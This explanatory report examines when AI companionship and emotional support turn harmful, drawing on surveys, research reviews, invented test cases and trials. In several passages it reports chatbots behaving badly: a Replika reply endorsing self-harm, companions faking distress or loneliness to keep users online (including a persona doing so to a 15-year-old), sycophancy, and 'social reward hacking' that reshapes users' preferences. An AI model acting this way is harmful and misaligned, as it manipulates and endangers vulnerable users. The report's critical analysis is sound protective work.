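# When AI Companionship and Emotional Support Become Harmful, and How to Draw the Line

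## What AI companionship is and why a boundary is hard to draw

AI companionship is an ongoing exchange with an AI system that a person experiences as a bond resembling friendship, family or romance. The system is nearly always a chatbot running on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what should come next. Some people use it for company. Others use it for comfort after a bad day, or for advice about a partner or parent, and never think of it as a companion. Emotional reliance means regularly turning to an AI system for comfort or reassurance, and it may be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it damages a person's functioning, human relationships or freedom to stop. The two are hard to tell apart because the messages can look identical. A man who tells a chatbot "I had an awful day" every evening may be unwinding before he calls his sister, or he may have stopped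 calling her.

People confided in programs long before the programs were good at conversation. The first recorded case is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what the user typed and turning the sentence into a question. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a program, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

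### Three kinds of system

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, sorts today's systems by what their makers built them to do. Companion apps, of which Replika and Character.AI are the best known in the West, are built and sold for the bond itself. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, users of such apps can customise a character and type in a backstory to give it "memories". For a fee, typically 10 to 20 dollars a month, they get more control over its looks, traits and voice. Replika charges extra for some relationship types, such as partner or spouse. Microsoft's XiaoIce, whose designers measure success partly by how many turns a conversation lasts, has talked with more than 660 million people since its launch.

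General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built for many tasks, but people also use them for emotional support. Therapeutic chatbots are designed to deliver a specific psychological treatment. Older ones pick their replies from a fixed set, and newer ones generate them. The word "therapy" on a product doesn't reliably indicate what the product does. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) gives the example of Ash, which Slingshot AI launched as the first AI designed for therapy. The company said that 50,000 people had tried it in testing, but nobody had run a randomised trial of its benefits or side effects.

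These categories matter when weighing evidence, because a good trial result for a structured treatment is weak evidence about an open-ended companion. But they are a poor guide to what people actually do. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which drew on a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. In both cases they liked the human-seeming warmth as well as things no human offers, such as constant availability and endless tolerance.

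*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had used ChatGPT in the past six months, while 8% had used Character.AI. Nearly a fifth had given their chatbot a name. One respondent called ChatGPT "Bestie" and counted it among their friends, although it isn't sold as a companion. People can use the same chatbot to draft emails and check facts by day and to talk at midnight. It answers in the same friendly tone, and a bond can grow out of ordinary work without the user choosing to form one. Rose Guingrich, a Princeton researcher, told Scientific American that she expects personal assistants to feel like companions to many people, whether or not they were designed that way.

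### How a model comes to sound caring

The warmth has four sources, which developers add in sequence. The first is training on a huge amount of human writing, which includes many examples of people consoling each other. The model can therefore respond to a message about a death in the family as a sympathetic friend would.

Developers next train the model on human approval. People compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to produce more of what the raters preferred. Li and colleagues note that this step can amplify supportive and deferential language. This makes the chatbot more pleasant to use, but it can also make the chatbot too agreeable, a tendency known as sycophancy.

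The operator, the company that provides the chatbot to the public, then adds a persona: written instructions that give the model a name, a manner and sometimes a life story. A model with a persona can pass as a person. In a controlled experiment that Li and colleagues cite, judges held text conversations with a person and a machine and had to say which was which. They picked GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model that the experimenters had prompted to play a person, as the human 73% of the time. Finally, the product gives the model memory by storing facts from past sessions and feeding them back to it, so that on Thursday it can ask how Tuesday's job interview went.

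None of these steps requires the system to feel anything, and users mostly know that. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communications researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of grieving users who knew they had not lost a person. Banks summed up their view for Scientific American as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". So a boundary cannot assume that attached users are simply confused about what they are talking to.

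### How many people do this, and how often

Published figures for American adults run from 4% to more than half. Most of that spread comes from the questions.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. One in ten had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 4% of adults, or roughly ten million people, used them for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over.

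The Elon survey's headline figure is much higher, at 27% of adult internet users. But its definition includes anyone who has used a language model "to amuse or entertain themselves", and amusement was the most common social use. Only 20% of that group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users. About 32% had discussed their feelings with one, or roughly 9% of adult internet users. Those figures are close to Pew's 4% and 10%, so the two surveys mostly agree when they measure the same behaviour.

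Other claims are harder to reconcile with Pew's findings. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a George Mason University poll of 507 adults in December 2025, in which 53.6% used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That is a larger share than Pew found using chatbots for any purpose two months later. Bockting and colleagues repeat a claim from Harvard Business Review that emotional support and companionship are now the main use of general-purpose chatbots. Those two uses come last in Pew's list, though a tenth of adults is still a lot of people.

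Estimates for teenagers vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025, found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) had reported the figure in its title and found that half of all teens were regular users. Again, the wording explains much of the gap. Slides by Michael Robb, who co-wrote that research, show the examples that went with the definition: chatting about your day, talking through feelings, customising a digital companion, or role-playing with characters from a favourite show. Under that definition, a teenager who had role-played with a cartoon character once, for fun, would count as having used an AI companion.

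Two newer surveys of young people fall in between. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, while about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* covers more than 5,500 American students, all at schools enrolled in the foundation's programmes. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, and just over one in ten talked to it for companionship. The first figure may include stressed students who used AI for something other than emotional support, such as finishing an essay.

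All of these figures cover people who have ever done something, or who did it at least once in a recent period, so they don't measure reliance. The figures drop sharply when researchers ask about frequency. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, but 8% did so weekly and 5% daily. Of all the children surveyed, 56% said they would go first to a trusted adult with such a problem, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

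Older data show a similar pattern among adults. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recruited 270 people in April 2024 who had used ChatGPT for emotional support more than once or twice. Nearly three quarters used it this way a couple of times a month or less, and about 6% did so daily or almost daily. Even among the 404 regular users of companion apps in an MIT Media Lab survey, only 15% logged on every day.

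How often people use a chatbot is still only a proxy for how much they rely on it. Some surveys measure reliance a little more directly by asking what would happen if the chatbot went away. In the Elon group, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" and 36% would not miss it at all. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, a survey of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support, found that 17% would have nobody else to talk to about their mental health. That 17% is probably the group to worry about most, because they have the most to lose from an unhealthy attachment, but they would also lose the most if someone took the chatbot away.

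Percentages can also mislead because pollsters count people, while a company studying its own logs may count conversations. Suppose 100 users each start one conversation a day, or 3,000 in a month, and ten of them seek comfort three times each that month. A pollster would report that 10% of users seek emotional support, the company would report that 1% of conversations involve it, and both would be right. If one of those ten instead talked to the chatbot about her loneliness twenty times a day, the share of conversations would rise to about 17%, but the share of users would still be 10%. The share of conversations alone therefore cannot show whether few or many people are involved.

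### Four places to draw a line

A boundary can be based on the user's condition, the system's behaviour, the product's features, or who is allowed to use it. The choice depends largely on what the person applying the boundary can know.

The user's condition is closest to what people care about, but a line drawn there would allow intervention only after someone had begun to lose sleep, drop friends or find that they could not stop. Applying it requires knowing how that person lives now and, ideally, how they lived before. A parent or a clinician may know this, but an operator has only text from one product. One respondent to the Elon survey described being very isolated because of health conditions and relying on AI for social needs. Whether that is overreliance depends on what human company the respondent could otherwise have had, which no transcript would settle. Another respondent vented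 suicidal feelings to a chatbot because they could do so "without fear of judgment or action". An operator that started checking on such users might learn more about their condition at first, but the users might then stop confiding in the chatbot.

A line based on the system's behaviour avoids most of these problems, because it concerns what the chatbot wrote, regardless of who was reading. Sometimes a single reply is enough to judge. Researchers who read nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021 found a case in which a user asked the app whether to cut themselves with a razor, and it replied that they should. Evaluators can condemn that answer without knowing the user's medical history. Reassurance is harder to judge. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 55% said that AI validates their feelings and 35% that it at times agrees with them too much. The same sentence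 could be validating as a first reply and too agreeable as the fortieth. Evaluators therefore need long transcripts as well as single answers, and a standard for assessing them. They also have to keep testing, because providers keep changing a chatbot's model, instructions and memory while keeping its name.

Regulators can inspect a product's features without reading anyone's private conversations, which makes features an attractive basis for regulation. Li and colleagues' review lists several that recur in research on companions: a name, avatar or voice; memory across sessions; replies that mirror and validate emotion; personalisation; and a framing as friend or partner. Regulators would need to know that a feature causes harm before banning or limiting it, but the review treats even the claim that these features strengthen the sense of a social presence as a hypothesis. Several also have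 harmless uses. For example, the same memory that lets a companion ask about a user's sick mother also lets an assistant resume work on last week's spreadsheet.

The bluntest boundary excludes a whole group, usually minors. Common Sense Media argues in *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18. Character.AI restricted one feature for this group in November 2025, when it banned open-ended chat for minors after lawsuits linked it to teenagers' suicides. Enforcing such a rule requires age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking whether a user is a minor. Whoever sets the rule also has to know that the group as a whole is better off without the product, because the rule excludes the people the product helps as well as those it harms. They also have to decide which products the rule covers. When Common Sense Media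 asked children which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and no companion app made the published list, so a ban limited to companion apps would not affect most of these children's conversations with AI.

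## Choosing what counts as help and what counts as harm

Drawing a line at any of those places still requires an idea of harm to justify it. People who argue about AI companions mostly rely on seven tests: whether the user feels better now, whether the user is better off months later, whether the user approves on reflection, whether daily life has suffered, whether human ties have weakened, whether the user is free to stop, and whether the system deceives or manipulates the user, even without measurable injury. Each test gets some cases badly wrong, so a usable definition has to combine several of them and specify which takes priority when they conflict.

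### Worse off than what?

Judging whether a chatbot harmed someone requires comparing their life with it to the life they would otherwise have had over the same period. A comparison of their life before and after they began using it can mislead. CTV News interviewed a man named Kitchen, from Oyen, Alberta, who discovered a chatbot in 2024 after his marriage ended. He had no friends, family or companions in the small community where he lives, and he used the chatbot more and more for counselling. A before-and-after comparison would show a man who had lost his human ties and now confided in software. But Kitchen says that without the chatbot he would likely have taken his own life. Nobody can check that claim, but it is based on the right kind of comparison.

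*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparing the user's actual life with two imagined ones, one without the AI companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. Under this definition, a companion causes harm if the user or somebody else ends up worse off overall than in either of the imagined cases.

The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a woman's well-being would be 4 out of 10 with no companion, is 6 with the one she has, and would be 7 with a version that let her log off without making her feel guilty. Her companion helps her by the first comparison and harms her by the second. Knox and colleagues say they do not count a mere failure to benefit as harm, but it is hard to say whether the missing point is a harm or a benefit she never got. Which comparison to use depends on the decision being made. A regulator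 considering a ban should ask what the woman would have instead, which may be nothing. An operator who could easily stop the product from making her feel guilty should compare it with the version that doesn't.

Knox and colleagues also trace harms to their sources in a diagram with three columns: causes on the left, traits of the companion in the middle, and harms on the right. The causes include commercial incentives, short design cycles and training that rewards engagement. The eleven harms range from reduced emotional well-being and reduced autonomy to death, and include some that no single user would notice, such as an unequal distribution of well-being across society. One chain runs from the companion being software, to the relationship having no natural end, to users feeling guilty about leaving. Each arrow marks a place where a designer or lawmaker could intervene. But the arrows are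 hypotheses. The researchers included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, and they looked for examples in science fiction, among other places. The diagram works well as a checklist of what to investigate, but it cannot show that a given product has hurt anyone.

### Relief now, well-being later

Relief is the easiest thing to measure, because a researcher can ask people how they feel before and after a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt this relief each day over a week of use, but it did not build up from one day to the next.

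Relief is an unreliable sign that a reply has helped, because a reply can soothe someone and still harm them. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, write that intensive chatbot use may reinforce maladaptive beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. For example, a man who suspects that his neighbours are spying on him may feel relieved when a chatbot agrees, but the agreement may also strengthen his suspicion. A useful reply may also bring no comfort, such as one telling a frightened user to have a lump examined this week.

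Measuring well-being months later would catch the case of the man with the neighbours, though perhaps too late to help him. It also needs a comparison group, because people lose jobs, fall in love and start medication over six months, and these events affect well-being too. Even then, a father who finds his AI companion easier company than his estranged daughter, and gives up on making peace with her, might well report being happier six months later. Whether he is better off depends on whether well-being means feeling good or living a life he finds meaningful, and a mood questionnaire measures only the first.

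### The user's own verdict

One answer is to let the father decide. Adults choose their own friends, and they know things about their lives that no researcher does. The strongest version of this test relies on what the user thinks on reflection, rather than what the user wants in the moment. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving the smoker a cigarette satisfies the immediate want but works against the wish to quit.

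*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) explains why even the reflective verdict may be unreliable. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want or value. Developers give the system a goal that represents those wants, and people then judge how well it has done. This assumes that the wants and judgements are independent of the system, but in a long relationship the system helps to form both. Socioaffective alignment is the attempt to align a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other.

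The risk is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers never intended. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that lengthen chats or raise ratings but harm the user's long-term well-being. Suppose that users rate agreement slightly above disagreement, so training makes the model more agreeable. After months of agreement, a user finds her friends' objections harder to take and rates agreement even higher. Her ratings keep rising, and if asked whether the companion is good for her, she sincerely says yes. This can happen without anyone planning it, and Kirk and colleagues think unplanned cases may be the most worrying.

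Kirk and colleagues connect the problem to three basic psychological needs. For competence, the question is whether a companion should give users what they want now or challenge them so that they grow later. For autonomy, it is how people can keep making their own choices while the companion is shaping their preferences. For relatedness, the need to belong, it is how to balance having a companion that works well with being close to people. They don't settle these questions, and they admit that it is hard to distinguish a legitimate change of mind from undue influence. Friends also change our preferences, and we don't usually consider that harmful.

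People can also judge their own chatbot use too harshly when they reflect on it. Someone who has read that only pathetic people talk to chatbots may condemn a habit that does them good, so it matters how they are asked. Kirk and colleagues want systems that help users notice dynamics "they would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". This suggests a more demanding test: whether the user would still approve after learning how the system produces its warmth and what its operator gains from it. It also helps to compare the answer with goals the person set before the relationship began.

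### Daily life and human ties

Clinicians tend to look for damage that other people can see, such as lost sleep, missed work or neglected children. This test doesn't depend on users recognizing the problem themselves. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026), an editorial that proposes a way of assessing bonds with AI systems, shows where the test misleads. A person with a disability who relies on a chatbot to write and communicate may be unable to work when it goes down, yet feel no bond with it. Another person may get to work on time every day and still suffer sustained distress that deserves a clinician's attention. Depression can also cause both the missed work and the long nights of chatting, in which case the chatting is a symptom or even a comfort.

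Counting a person's human ties can mislead. A woman might talk through her situation with a chatbot and then leave a violent partner whose relatives were her whole social circle, which would leave her with fewer ties but a better life. Hours of use are no better as a measure. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a much more central role for the AI in managing emotions.

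Whether people use a chatbot in place of human contact seems to matter more than how attached they are to it. Lakhan describes a 15-item attachment scale that other researchers developed with 1,259 participants. It separates emotional closeness to an AI system from social substitution, which means using AI instead of interacting with people. Loneliness was associated with substitution but not with overall attachment. That doesn't show which caused which, but it suggests that someone worried about a friend should ask which plans the chatbot has replaced before asking how fond the friend is of it.

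### Freedom to stop, and the trouble with "addiction"

Most of us think of addiction as wanting to stop and being unable to, and some researchers apply the word to AI companionship. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) studies teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots. According to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, the 318 posts contained evidence of all six components of behavioural addiction: conflict over the habit, growing preoccupation, withdrawal, escalating use, relapse, and use to change one's mood. Treuer and Incze also favour an addiction framework. The label is attractive in practice because clinicians already know how to ask gamblers about cravings and failed attempts to quit.

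The posts show that some teenagers feel unable to control their use, but can't show how many. The six components were spread over 318 posts, so they may not all occur in any one person. Namvarpour and colleagues also found that teenagers commonly disengaged when they recognised the harm, got involved in offline life again, or ran into new restrictions on the platform.

In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue against labelling chatbot use an addiction. Researchers had already developed at least four questionnaires intended to measure ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. The three authors argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning, which research on chatbots had not supplied.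 They fear that the label will lead to pointless treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

Later reviews have not filled the gap. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, examined 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used "addiction", "dependence" and "reliance" interchangeably. One study's stated topic was reliance, but it dealt with emotional bonding, and another counted cheating on coursework as problematic use. Most of the studies collected data at only one point in time, and more than half sampled university students. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires built around craving and withdrawal may also confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A student who would panic if ChatGPT went down the night before a deadline could score highly without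 ever having confided in it.

"Attachment" is disputed for a different reason. Psychologists use the word for a specific kind of bond, first described between infants and their carers. De Freitas argues that bonds with AI companions qualify because they show all four established markers: users try to stay close to the companion, grieve when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives. Replika users, for example, expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. De Freitas concedes that the last marker, security, has the weakest support.

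Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covered 12 studies. The reviewers accepted that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but concluded that the studies did not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They described involvement as a wide spectrum.

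We can draw a boundary without settling this argument. People are attached to their sisters and would be devastated to lose one, but nobody calls that a disorder. Lakhan therefore assesses three things separately: how strong the bond is, how flexibly the person can adjust it, and what its consequences are. Lakhan gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, someone feels close to a companion and grieves when it changes, but can still pause and get on with life. In the second, someone keeps chatting despite other goals that matter to them, loses sleep for a sustained period, or feels marked distress when they try to pause. Only the second calls for a closer look. Lakhan offers no cut-off score because nobody has followed users for long enough to set one.

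Whether a user is free to stop is an incomplete measure of harm. A user who could quit at any time may still follow one piece of lethal advice. A disabled user who needs a chatbot to communicate can't give it up without serious hardship, but that is no reason to take it away. It also matters why stopping is difficult. De Freitas points out that some companions simulate distress when a user tries to leave, so leaving seems to mean abandoning someone in need as well as giving up a source of comfort. That makes it harder to leave, even for a user with excellent self-control.

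### Deception without a measurable injury

Suppose the companion tells a user at bedtime that it will be lonely without her. She stays ten more minutes, then sleeps well. She would report no injury on a questionnaire, yet many people would say the operator did wrong by using a false statement to change what she did. Knox and colleagues list deception as a harm in its own right. Under that approach, evaluators can find the false statement in a transcript without following the user for a year.

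A ban on every false statement of feeling would forbid fiction along with the sales tactic. If the same woman had invented a pirate captain and asked him to pine for her, his pining would deceive nobody. Knox and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it requires the victim to come to believe something false. But it also requires wilful misrepresentation, and a model may have learned its bedtime plea in training without anybody choosing it. A better test is whether the falsehood affects a belief the user relies on to make a decision, for instance that she is talking to a licensed therapist or that her companion will suffer if she leaves. If an operator knows about the plea and keeps it, not having intended it originally is a poor excuse.

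### Whether simulated empathy is worth having

Chatbots often write sentences like "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting", and people disagree about whether such sentences are kind or mildly deceptive. *AI in the friend zone* (Demanuele, 2025) describes a University of Toronto panel in September 2025 that presented both views. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht accepted that a system without consciousness or emotions cannot be empathic, but he found it remarkable that it can still produce empathic statements "that make people feel heard and cared for". In a study he had recently published, people rated AI-written responses as more empathetic than human ones in some contexts. People also run out of compassion, while a chatbot answers the tenth message of the night as patiently as the first. On this view, empathy should be judged by its effect on the person receiving it, even if the chatbot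 feels nothing.

Inzlicht was responding to Jocelyn Maclure, a professor at McGill University, who had argued that a genuine relationship needs two conscious moral agents who recognise each other as worthy of concern. Maclure wants people to describe chatbots as tools. Others, including the psychologist Anat Perry and the sociologist Sherry Turkle, hold a related view, that it isn't care if the one giving it gives up nothing and asks for nothing in return. When a friend sits up with you until two although she has work in the morning, part of the comfort is learning that you matter that much to her. You can't learn this from a chatbot's staying, because it gives up nothing to stay.

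Inzlicht's ratings can't refute this, because they measure how the words come across, and the critics are talking about what the words are evidence of. But the critics' argument doesn't show that the person who receives the words is worse off. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, make part of that argument testable. They found that chatbots meet several of the criteria psychologists use for close relationships, such as frequent contact, but differ most from human partners in mutuality. Because a chatbot has no tangible needs, its user misses the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. If that is right, heavy users should get worse at compromise, or at least practice it less.

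De Freitas's account of simulated distress suggests that designers would make this problem worse if they tried to fix it by giving the companion needs. Users would make real sacrifices, such as staying up late to console the companion, and nobody would benefit.

How much the missing reciprocity matters also depends on what the person would have without the chatbot. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of discussions on YouTube, notes that the demands of modern life leave many human partners emotionally unavailable, and that people who have experienced neglect can find an AI companion's reliability restorative. Jelena Markovic, another member of the Toronto panel, called this a structural problem. She said that people no longer form communities as they used to, and that they turn to AI companions while society fails to address the cause. For someone who would otherwise be alone,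 a chatbot may be much better than nothing, even if it is a poor substitute for a patient friend.

For an adult who understands what the system is, the absence of feeling behind its words is not a harm in itself. It matters when the system claims feelings to change what the user does, or when the user stops practising give and take with people. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, add that simulated empathy comes without accountability. Unlike a friend who gives terrible advice, a chatbot doesn't have to face the user afterwards, so only a person or a company can answer for the advice.

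### A working definition

An AI system harms someone when using it leaves them substantially worse off than they would otherwise have been in their well-being, daily functioning, human relationships or freedom to stop using it. An operator wrongs a user when its system deceives or manipulates them about something they rely on to make a decision, even if the user isn't harmed.

"Otherwise" means without the system when deciding whether to take it away, and with a realistic better version when deciding how to change it. Relief is one benefit among others and never proves that all is well. An adult's considered judgement settles close cases, unless there is reason to think the system has shaped it, and a child's carries less weight. Poor functioning, shrinking social ties and failed attempts to stop are reasons to look for the cause. Heavy use, romantic language, a named persona and a preference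 for talking to AI are not enough by themselves to show harm, as Lakhan notes. The more a step could hurt the user, the more evidence it should require, so deleting a manipulative line from a persona needs much less proof than cutting someone off from their main source of comfort.

### Three test cases

The people in these cases are invented.

Case A is a 61-year-old who lives alone, an hour from the nearest town, and talks to a general-purpose chatbot for half an hour every night. This person still sees two old friends every other week and recently went a week without the chatbot while visiting family.

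Case B is a 35-year-old who, over six months, has gone from using a companion app for 20 minutes a day to three hours a day. In the same period, B has stopped playing weekly football, stopped answering a brother's calls and started arriving late for work. B has tried twice to cut down and failed.

Case C is a 15-year-old who has spent two months in a romance with a persona on a companion app. School, sleep and friendships seem unchanged. When C says goodnight, the persona says it will be miserable alone.

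| Test | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-being months later | No sign of decline | Probably lower, cause unknown | Too early to tell |
| Considered judgement | Approves | Wants to cut down | Approves, but is 15 |
| Daily functioning | Intact | Slipping | Intact |
| Human ties | Stable | Shrinking | Stable so far |
| Freedom to stop | Yes | Impaired | Untested |
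| Deception or manipulation | None apparent | None apparent | Yes, at goodnight |

All three feel better after a chat, so relief can't be used to tell them apart. A's nightly habit is emotional reliance, but nothing suggests overreliance. A rule that flagged users by frequency would flag A, and might take away half an hour of company that no one else is going to provide. The assessment would change if A began visiting friends less because the chatbot was less trouble.

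B shows the signs of overreliance and deserves help regardless, but it's still unclear whether the app has harmed B. The app may have crowded out football and B's brother. Or B may have become depressed first, withdrawn from everyone, and found only the app's company bearable. Knowing the order of events would help decide between these explanations, as would a trial reduction in use that B agrees to. The app was probably part of the problem if B starts answering the phone again during the trial. But if B just sits alone, the app probably wasn't the main cause, and removing it would make things worse.

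C has no visible injury, yet C's case gives the clearest reason to change the product. The persona's goodnight line uses a false claim of suffering to keep a child online, and the operator should remove it without waiting for C's grades to fall. Whether a 15-year-old should have a romantic persona is a harder question. Common Sense Media's view that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18 is more persuasive here because C has had little experience of human romance to compare this one with. Another reason is the point Anastasia Kuzminykh made at the Toronto panel, that it is easy, especially for children, to deal with someone who never shows a negative emotion. But two months of intact sleep, schoolwork and friendships are some evidence that C is coping, and C might move to a less careful app if this one excluded C. People who agree on every fact about C can still disagree about a ban,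 because they differ on whether it is worse to restrict a teenager who would have been fine or to fail to protect one who would not have been.

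## What trials and long-term studies show

To find out whether the app harmed B, the invented 35-year-old who went from 20 minutes a day to three hours, we would need to see the same six months without the app, which is impossible. Researchers can approximate this for a group by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, or to a chatbot or none, and comparing the groups afterwards. Several teams have run such trials, mostly lasting about a month. Others have followed, for up to a year, people who chose how much to use a chatbot. The trials mostly find small average effects or none. The studies of self-chosen use more often find a link with harm, but they provide much weaker evidence of what caused it.

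### Relief after a conversation

Relief from loneliness is the best-supported benefit of AI companionship, and also the shortest-lasting. In the experiments De Freitas describes, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard, and less because the chatbot was skilled at conversation.

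*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a similar gain in momentary happiness. One group wrote journal entries on several topics, spending about a minute on each, while the other sent its first thoughts to a chatbot and kept talking for the same total time. The chatbot group was happier afterward. In *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026) suggest how this happened. The chatbot mirrored each person's mood but replied in slightly more positive language, and the person's own messages gradually became more positive too.

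De Freitas cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. But a stranger you text every day can become a friend, so it makes sense that a stranger would help about as much as a chatbot in one conversation and more over time.

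### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, all of which used ChatGPT. The groups differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

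By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Both coefficients were −0.02, on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial (a coefficient of 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. They also scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). These associations are small, and the trial's random assignment can't show whether longer use caused them, because participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

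The comparison between voice and text has a subtler weakness, because it adjusts for time spent. After that adjustment, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, although these advantages faded with heavier use. But voice also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 with text), and people who type for ten minutes a day may differ from people who talk for ten. Adjusting for time therefore loses some of the protection against such differences that random assignment provides.

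### How lonely users can make a harmless product look harmful

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 chatbot users, 200 are lonely and score 3 on a four-point loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 2. The chatbot has no effect on loneliness, but lonely people have emptier evenings, so they are more likely to choose to talk to it for an hour.

| Daily use (invented figures) | Lonely people | Other people | Share who are lonely | Average loneliness |
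|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 540 | 10% | 2.10 |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 180 | 25% | 2.25 |
| 60 minutes | 80 | 80 | 50% | 2.50 |

Loneliness is causing the use here, but average loneliness still rises with each step up in use, just as it would if the chatbot were making people lonely. Researchers call this reverse causation, and it can make even a helpful product look harmful. If an hour a day lowered each user's loneliness by 0.1, the heaviest users would still average 2.40, compared with 2.10 for the lightest.

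Researchers can measure loneliness at the start and compare people who began equally lonely. That works in this example because the lonely people score 3 whether they talk for five minutes or sixty. Fang and colleagues made this kind of adjustment, but it can't account for events after the first survey. If someone's partner leaves in week two, that person will probably be lonelier by week four and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on their loneliness. Surveying the same people many times lets researchers compare each person with their own past, which removes the influence of stable traits such as shyness, but not of events such as the breakup.

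Randomly assigning the amount of use deals with both problems. If a coin toss assigns 500 of these people to five minutes a day and 500 to an hour, each group will contain about 100 lonely people and average about 2.2. If the groups then differ by more than chance can explain, the extra 55 minutes caused the difference, provided that most people follow their instructions and few drop out.

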